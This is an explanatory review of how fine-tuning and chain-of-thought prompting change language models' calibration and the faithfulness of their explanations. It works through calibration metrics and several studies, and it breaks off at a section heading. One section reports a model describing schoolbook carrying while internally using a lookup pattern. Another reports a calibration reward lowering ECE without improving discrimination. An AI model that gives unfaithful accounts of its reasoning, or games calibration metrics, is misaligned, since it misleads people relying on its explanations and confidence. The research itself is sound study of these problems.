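# How fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting affect the calibration and explanations of language models

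## What calibration is, and how confidence and explanations are measured

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. The same idea applies to language models, which answer fluently whether or not they are right. Someone who cannot check an answer can judge it only by the model's confidence and its explanation.

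Developers fine-tune language models to make them more useful, and users get better answers to hard questions by asking for the reasoning first. Since 2022, researchers have reported that both practices can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, and that its explanations can be wrong or misrepresent how it reached the answer. Other studies have found the opposite, often because they measured confidence differently, so the measures need to be distinguished carefully.

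### Base models, post-training and prompting

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A base model has learned only to make these predictions, using a very large body of text. Its probabilities are often well calibrated, so it is the natural baseline for measuring the effects of any later changes developers make.

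All of that later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on example instructions and responses. Used alone, it is also called instruction tuning. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The reward model then scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

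Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference with an automatic check, such as a program that compares a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the reward as a correctness label, 1 or 0. The reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a solid derivation.

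Prompting changes the text a model reads without changing the model itself. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, write such a prompt as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n$, where each $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer, and the last question, $x_n$, is left unanswered.

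A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users can elicit it with worked examples that include the reasoning, or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Post-training has taught many recent models to write one unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, computes $5^2 + 12^2 = 169$, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. This helps the model calculate the perimeter, and it also makes the probability of the final answer conditional on the steps already written.

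### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definitions that papers on language models still use. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. This is a property of a collection of answers, since any single answer is just right or wrong.

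Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

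To see how well a model is calibrated, researchers draw a reliability diagram. They sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The basic plot doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few answers.

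Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. The formula weights the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin by the bin's share of the answers.

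Suppose a model answers five questions with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and 0 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

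$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

To calculate the Brier score for the same ten answers, each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to a total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.285. Lower is better for both scores.

Now suppose the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are right, so confidence equals accuracy and ECE drops to zero, yet the confidence gives no clue to which four answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, the capacity of a confidence measure to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes AUROC as the share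 of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. Perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. In this example every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

The original ten answers also have an AUROC of 0.5, because six of their 24 pairs are in the right order, six are in the wrong order and twelve are ties. The last row of the table has the same confidences and the same total of six right answers, but five of the six have a confidence of 0.9.

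| Ten answers, six right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 (three right), five at 0.6 (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.9 (five right), five at 0.6 (one right) | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.92 |

The last model has the worst ECE of the three but is by far the most useful to someone deciding which answers to check. It has the best Brier score because that score adds two parts, which *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls calibration and refinement. In this example, calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and refinement is the uncertainty that remains within each confidence group. The first model scores 0.045 on calibration and 0.24 on refinement, while the last scores 0.085 and 0.08, so the last model is slightly worse calibrated but much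 better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model can minimise it on average only by reporting the true probability of being right. ECE, by contrast, falls to zero if the model reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so adding the same amount to every confidence can worsen calibration without changing AUROC.

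ECE can improve without discrimination improving. When Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with an added reward for calibration, ECE fell but AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few common values until the average was about right.

ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the bins. If the last row of the table used a single bin from 0.5 to 1, that bin would hold all ten answers, with average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.6. ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 without any change in the model. Papers commonly use ten bins of equal width. *Self-Calibrating Language Models* also reports a version with equal numbers of answers per bin, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration* uses a smoothed version without bins.

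### Why ECE can turn into a measure of accuracy

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, all its answers fall in the top bin, so its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy, which is its error rate. Its Brier score is the same, because each right answer adds 0 and each wrong one adds 1. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) notes that one of the methods it compares outputs only all-or-nothing predictions, so that method's ECE and Brier score are just its classification error.

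Confidences only have to be close to 1 for this to happen. If a model gives 0.99 to every answer, its ECE is 0.02 on an easy test where it gets 97% right and 0.39 on a hard test where it gets 60% right. On both tests, its confidence does nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE on easy tests.

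This is common with language models. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) compared datasets with average accuracies from 0.5 to 0.9 and found that models stated high confidence on all of them, so calibration error was large where the questions were hard. Larger models had lower calibration error, mostly because they got more answers right and not because they were less overconfident. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found many instruction-tuned models that put nearly all their probability on a single answer option. They argue that when confidences cluster like this, ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy, so they plot the distribution of confidences next to every ECE.

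How to interpret a change in ECE therefore depends on whether accuracy rose or fell. If fine-tuning raises accuracy and lowers ECE while the model's confidences stay near 1, the drop in ECE may come entirely from the gain in accuracy. Only AUROC or the distribution of confidences can then show whether the confidence itself improved. If accuracy and ECE both rise, the gain in accuracy cannot explain the higher ECE, so there is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning made the confidence worse.

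### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All these scores take a confidence as given. For a language model there are at least three places to get one.

The answer-token probability is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For multiple-choice questions, researchers take the highest of the probabilities of the letters A to D. For free-form answers, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each, for example, give 0.60. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, which in this case gives back 0.95, but neither number is obviously the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, also point out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris",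 "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Probability then spreads over several phrasings of one answer, and the model's confidence can look low when only its wording varies.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a number or in words such as "very high". Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the confidence that ordinary users see. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it doesn't separate whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty from whether it puts that signal into words accurately. Stated confidence also depends on how the question is phrased.

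To measure agreement confidence, researchers ask the model the same question many times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share of the total. Nakkiran and colleagues use a strong language model to reduce each response to a short answer before grouping, and then check whether the most common answer is right. This solves the wording problem but requires many runs per question. It also measures consistency, so a model whose training data was full of some misconception may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample and score an agreement of 1.

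The three measures of confidence can differ for the same answer. Suppose a model answers a physics question ten times, using a chain of thought each time, and chooses option B six times and option C four times. In one of the runs that end in B, the reasoning has just concluded that B is correct, so the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.99. When asked how sure it is, it writes 90%. The confidence in B is therefore 0.99 by answer-token probability, 0.9 by stated confidence and 0.6 by agreement. The answer-token probability is conditional on the reasoning in that run, while the agreement confidence averages over the different ways the reasoning could have gone. The stated confidence is the number the model tends to write at that point. If answers like this one are right six times in ten, only the agreement confidence is calibrated.

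Measured differences can be just as large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested several ways of asking models for their confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. One was P(True), a cross between answer-token probability and stated confidence: the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". For the base version of the open model Gemma 3 27B, ECE was 0.04 with P(True) and 0.52 with a stated percentage. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and three of them are always wrong. A model that tends to write high percentages for every option gets a worse score this way than it would if asked only about the answer it chose. However, P(True) had a much lower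 ECE even though it was tested the same way.

Müller and colleagues avoided another source of noise by applying four confidence measures to the same 685,000 stored responses from instruction-tuned and reasoning models to science and maths questions. Only agreement confidence was well calibrated. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a model is "well calibrated" unless they know which confidence measure was used.

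### Sound, faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is sound if its facts are true and its steps support the answer, faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, and persuasive if it convinces people. The literature more often calls this last property plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

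A simple sum illustrates the difference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Barez and colleagues retell the case of 36 + 59. Part of the model's computation worked like a lookup table, with a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while other features calculated. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That explanation is sound, because carrying does give 95, and most readers would find it convincing. But it is not faithful, because it leaves out the lookup table.

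A model that adds column by column but never carries might report that 6 + 9 leaves a 5, that 3 + 5 makes 8, and that the answer is 85. This explanation is faithful but unsound, and a hurried reader may well accept it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written that it combined a stored pattern for numbers of about that size with some calculation, it would have described its own process more accurately but probably persuaded fewer people.

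Papers differ on whether an explanation must be sound to be faithful. Barez and colleagues count soundness among four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. The other three are that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that they leave out nothing critical. But they grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. That seems a decisive reason not to require it, since people looking for a model's mistakes need accurate reports of bad reasoning, and those reports would count as unfaithful under a definition that requires soundness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes an earlier definition, from Camburu, in which faithfulness concerns how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision process, not whether its argument is correct for the task.

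The three properties also need different tests. A person or a program can check the facts and steps for soundness, and researchers can ask readers whether an explanation is persuasive. Faithfulness is much harder to test, because the explanation has to match how the model reached its answer, which readers cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in testing it, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead change the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or they look inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

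An explanation that measurably helps people may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions as a result, because the highlights are in effect a confidence signal with good discrimination. Yet every highlight misrepresents how the system decided.

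Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any readable account of a computation with billions of numbers leaves most of it out. Barez and colleagues require only that an explanation get the causally important factors right, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. By that standard, the model's explanation that it added 36 + 59 by carrying is partly faithful, because the model did do some addition. How much the missing lookup table matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The omission makes no difference to someone checking the sum, but it would mislead someone trying to predict how the model will handle other sums.

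## The 2023 study that linked both side effects

Zhang and colleagues appear to have been the first to claim that making language models more useful can harm both their calibration and their explanations. They concluded that fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting "can lead to miscalibration and unreliable natural language explanations". They released their study in December 2023 and published the final version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

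Their main subject was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Their results contradicted the expectation that a few examples would raise accuracy and leave calibration alone. One might expect this because base models are often well calibrated and a prompt doesn't alter the model.

### How the study measured calibration

The base models had between 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and came from LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat. All of these are small and old by current standards, and none was trained with the reinforcement learning that now teaches models to reason at length before answering.

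The tasks included text classification and reasoning. One reasoning task was Commonsense QA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The prompts contained zero to eight solved examples.

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence throughout as answer-token probability, which depends on all the text before the answer. Adding an example to the prompt or asking for reasoning can therefore change a model's confidence on the same question. The researchers sorted these confidences into ten bins and calculated ECE. They didn't ask the models to state how sure they were, so the study's conclusions about calibration may not apply to stated confidence.

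### More examples raised both accuracy and calibration error

The table shows the problem in the results for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Commonsense QA. The first three columns give the study's figures. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident in every bin. If it was underconfident in some bins, its average confidence was lower than this sum.

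| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, if overconfident in every bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.048 | 0.404 |
| 1 | 0.589 | 0.232 | 0.821 |
| 8 | 0.653 | 0.289 | 0.942 |

A single example raised accuracy by 23 percentage points and made ECE almost five times as large. Seven more examples raised accuracy by another 6 points, and ECE rose again. Because accuracy and ECE rose together, the higher accuracy can't explain the higher ECE. Under the assumption in the last column, confidence rose about 1.8 times as much as accuracy, both from zero examples to one and from one to eight.

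The low ECE without examples is less impressive than it looks, though. A model that guessed at random among five options and gave each a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, yet right only 20% of the time. LLaMA-30B's accuracy of 35.6% was not far above that. Part of the first example's effect was to raise both confidence and accuracy, so that the model went from usually wrong to usually right. Most users would welcome that change, provided they didn't take the probabilities at face value.

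With eight examples, it would be a serious mistake to take the model's confidence scores at face value. If its average confidence was 0.942, its wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least 0.83. The right answers made up 0.653 of the total, so they could add at most 0.653 to the average, even with a confidence of 1 each. The wrong answers had to add the other 0.289, and dividing that by their 0.347 share of the total gives 0.83. With one example, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.56.

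Zhang and colleagues give an example of a confident error on a question about being blind and paralyzed. The 30B model chose a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97. Someone who checked only answers with a confidence below 0.95 would have missed the error.

A perfectly calibrated model would still get about three in a hundred answers wrong at 0.97 confidence, so one such error doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. The evidence is in the averages, which suggest that high confidence in wrong answers was common with eight examples.

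The effect of adding still more examples is less clear. In an earlier version for a NeurIPS workshop, Zhang and colleagues warned that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse with more examples and with larger models. In the conference version, they instead report that calibration gets worse with the first few examples and then improves. But LLaMA-30B's calibration on Commonsense QA had improved little, if at all, by the end of the range. Its ECE with eight examples was still higher than with one, and six times as high as with none. The reported pattern may describe the tasks taken together, but eight examples may not be enough to get past the initial worsening on a particular task.

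Li et al. (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Achieve Calibration with In-Context Learning?*, provide some independent support for the finding about small numbers of examples. In controlled experiments with scarce labelled data, they found miscalibration with every learning method they tried, including supervised fine-tuning and in-context learning. They also found it difficult to improve accuracy and calibration at the same time. The miscalibration results make it less likely that Zhang and colleagues' finding is a quirk of how they wrote their prompts, and suggest that having few examples is a problem even when the model is trained on them.

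Both groups call this a trade-off, which is a little too strong if it means that users must choose between accuracy and calibration. Li et al. combined predictions from varied examples or prompts and got better calibration with comparable or better performance. Zhang et al. also reduced calibration error after the fact with a scaling-binning calibrator. Accuracy and overconfidence rose together in the experiments, but the results don't imply that they must.

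### The comparison with fine-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models tended to be more accurate than the LLaMA base models they were built on, but worse calibrated. As with the added examples, better accuracy can't explain the worse calibration.

Comparing Alpaca and Vicuna with LLaMA shows the effect of fine-tuning more clearly than the other pairs of models do. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training LLaMA on instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated. Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Comparing either model with the LLaMA model of the same size therefore isolates the effect of the additional training. Neither model had preference tuning, so supervised fine-tuning alone is enough to make a model less calibrated.

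Comparisons with LLaMA2-Chat are harder to interpret. Meta built it by applying supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to Llama 2, a later base model with more training data than the first LLaMA family, which supplied the study's base models. A difference between one of those models and LLaMA2-Chat could therefore come from the new base model, the supervised fine-tuning or the RLHF, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A fair test would compare LLaMA2-Chat with Llama 2 itself, and ideally also with a checkpoint saved between the two stages of fine-tuning.

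### The evidence on chain of thought is weaker

The Commonsense QA figures don't isolate the effect of chain of thought, because they compare prompts with different numbers of examples. Each example in a chain-of-thought prompt contains a question, some reasoning and an answer, so the first one shows the model both the format of the task and how to reason about it. Accuracy also jumps when that first example is added. The rise in ECE from 0.048 to 0.232 could be due to the reasoning, the solved example, or both.

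To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples, one would keep the same eight questions and answers in the prompt and include the reasoning in only one version. Suppose ECE was 0.10 without the reasoning and 0.29 with it. The reasoning would then be the likely cause of the overconfidence. If ECE was 0.29 in both versions, the examples alone would be enough to explain it. Accuracy would probably differ between the two versions too, so the comparison should also include AUROC, to check whether discrimination had worsened or the model had become more confident about everything.

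The reasoning is a plausible cause, since a model that has just written an argument for option B tends to give B a high probability. But this is an argument about how the models work, and changing the number of examples doesn't test it.

### What the check of explanations left open

To test the other half of the claim, Zhang and colleagues checked whether models' explanations on Commonsense QA were correct. They found that models that answered more questions correctly also wrote correct explanations more often.

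This is reasonable evidence that the explanations were unreliable, in the sense that many were wrong, but poor evidence that the methods that raised accuracy made them worse. If explanations improve along with answers, a method that produces more right answers should also produce more correct explanations. Going from one example to eight should then have improved LLaMA-30B's explanations even as its calibration got worse. In that case, whatever caused the overconfidence probably did not also harm the explanations.

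Matching totals also don't show which answers had correct explanations. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and writes 65 correct explanations, the two groups might be identical, or they might overlap on as few as 30 questions. If they were identical, a reader could treat a bad explanation as a warning of a wrong answer. If they overlapped on only 30, every wrong answer would have a correct explanation and more than half of the right answers would have faulty ones, so a reader who relied on that warning would reject only right answers.

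The check assessed the soundness of the explanations but not their faithfulness, so even the correct explanations may not report what led the model to its answers. For instance, a model might have memorized a Commonsense QA question from its training data and written a sensible argument for an answer it would have given anyway. A grader would mark both the answer and the explanation correct.

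## Which stage of fine-tuning harms calibration

The results for Alpaca and Vicuna suggest that supervised fine-tuning may harm calibration. But most chat models then go through preference tuning, and many now also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To find out which stage harms calibration, researchers need checkpoints from before and after each one.

### The first before-and-after comparisons

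*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, as measured by answer-token probability. An RLHF model looked badly overconfident, but adjusting its temperature fixed most of the problem. Temperature is a number that divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens before they become probabilities, so raising it makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps their order. If one such adjustment is enough, RLHF has exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them.

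OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known illustration of the effect, a pair of reliability diagrams for a subset of MMLU. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, but after post-training the ECE is 0.074. The diagrams only compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or RLHF caused the increase.

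### Six model pairs on the same questions

The clearest recent measurement comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who compared the calibration of the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using answer-token probability as the measure of confidence. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the model and the format at the same time.

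| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
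| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Both rose in all six pairs.

These averages combine results that vary widely between models. Tuning alone raised ECE by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. For the two Llama models, the template harmed calibration about as much as the tuning did, or slightly more. The conclusion that tuning is the main cause therefore rests mostly on the Qwen and Gemma results.

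The highest ECE in the table, 0.421 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, is about as high as it could be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted the probabilities of all four options, but their numbers look more like a calculation on the chosen answer alone. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen answers. Across all four options, its ECE is only 0.21, because the three rejected options are right 14% of the time each and so contribute much smaller gaps. Gemma's ECE matches the first figure. If the calculation did use only the chosen answer, the model was almost certain of nearly every answer it gave.

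When the models were asked for their confidence through P(True), a stated percentage or a verbal scale, the base model still had a lower ECE than its tuned version in all 18 comparisons. The template's effect was less consistent. With P(True), it raised ECE for three tuned models and lowered it for the other three. The template affects confidence partly by marking an answer as the model's own, which is a separate problem from the effect of training.

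These were finished models, though, and their developers had used several kinds of post-training. The comparison can't say which kind did the harm.

### The evidence against supervised fine-tuning

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained their own models to separate the stages. They started with LLaMA-7B and two sets of instructions and responses: the synthetic Alpaca data, generated from 175 seed tasks, and conversations that thousands of volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. They cut both sets to the same size and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. They then measured token probabilities on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

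Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and ordinary fine-tuning on the Alpaca data did the most harm. In almost every run, calibration got worse as training went on. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the decline can't be explained by models losing their ability to do the tasks while keeping their old confidence.

But some results conflict with the idea that supervised fine-tuning is harmful in itself. After one epoch on the OpenAssistant data, the fine-tuned model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA. The Alpaca data had a similar effect when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Later epochs with LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001. One pass through varied data, or a method that limits how much the model can change, may therefore be harmless or even improve calibration.

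Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to a model already trained on Alpaca and found no significant further rise in ECE over three epochs. This is weak evidence about how RLHF affects calibration, because they used LoRA for this stage too, and they had just found that LoRA protects calibration. They also started from a model that was already poorly calibrated, which left less room for its calibration to worsen.

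### The evidence that preference tuning does more harm

Nakkiran and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion using three published models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with DPO on top of that. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of preference tuning.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement confidence by drawing 50 samples for each trivia or maths question. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the model with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The researchers had expected this because supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's next-token training objective, while DPO replaces it.

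Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran a more controlled comparison by training copies of one tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The seven test tasks included news classification, commonsense questions, trivia and school maths. For classification and multiple choice, they measured confidence as the probability of the answer token. For trivia and maths, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

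| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning performed far better than GRPO or DPO. But the table only partly supports the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both methods lowered ECE. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, so most of the apparent improvement in calibration probably came from getting more answers right. AUROC hardly changed. DPO made discrimination slightly worse, which is the best evidence of harm in this experiment.

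There are two reasons not to treat this as a test of ordinary post-training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how each method affects a tuned model rather than a base model. Xie and colleagues also trained the model on the same seven kinds of task they tested, including questions about whether its own answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on such questions comes close to training the model to be calibrated, which fine-tuning on general instructions does not.

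### Confident errors from one stage to the next

Developers seldom publish a model from every stage of training, but the Tülu 3 team released versions of Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the base model and these three versions on 22,267 factual questions, along with three models from a Mistral lineage very similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues used.

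The study's main measure is the number of confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. This number doesn't measure calibration by itself, because a model that becomes more confident for good reasons will also make a few more confident errors. The last column below therefore gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the study's figures.

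| Stage | Confident and right, share of questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.5% | 63 | 4% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 13.0% | 186 | 6% |
| Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | 0.4% | 13 | 14% |
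| Mistral after DPO | 15.0% | 655 | 17% |

In the Tülu 3 lineage, the rate of confident errors rose 13.7-fold from the base model to the final one. This increase is the product of two changes. The final model gave about 4.2 times as many confident answers, most of them right, and a confident answer was about 3.3 times as likely to be wrong. Only the second change is clearly a decline in reliability, but it is a large one. Among answers above the 0.95 threshold, the error rate rose from one in 25 to more than one in eight.

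Every stage of fine-tuning harmed calibration in this model lineage. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by about four percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, slightly less with DPO, and two with RLVR. These results give little support to the view that DPO causes the harm and supervised fine-tuning is harmless.

The Mistral lineage supports that view less strongly than it first appears to. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and jumped to 655 after DPO, but the fall came from a change in style. The base model gave answers about three tokens long, while the fine-tuned model wrote sentences of ten or more, and words such as "the" and "official" have plausible alternatives that lower the average token probability. Confident right answers became just as rare. Huang and colleagues note that with a lower threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model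 made more confident errors than the base model. The share in the last column also rose after supervised fine-tuning, though it is based on only about 90 confident answers.

The threshold's meaning depends on answer length. A three-token answer that barely passes has a whole-answer probability of 0.86, so a model could be calibrated on whole answers and still be wrong in up to 14% of the cases that pass. The rise across the Tülu 3 stages is therefore better evidence than the level at any one stage, particularly since the answers stayed about three tokens long throughout.

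The exact multiple of 13.7 is also unreliable. In different places, the paper gives 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the base Llama 3.1 8B on these questions, and its tables are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy. The order of the stages is more believable, because a single table reports all four under the same protocol.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat template on three other pairs of models. The tuned Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors with the template and 108 without it, compared with 18 for its base model. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama, about two thirds for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral-7B. As on MMLU, the template's relative effect was largest for Llama. The changed weights also contributed, but for two of the three models they accounted for less of the increase than the template did.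 Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the dominant part of the overconfidence to the weights.

### Why supervised fine-tuning harms some models and not others

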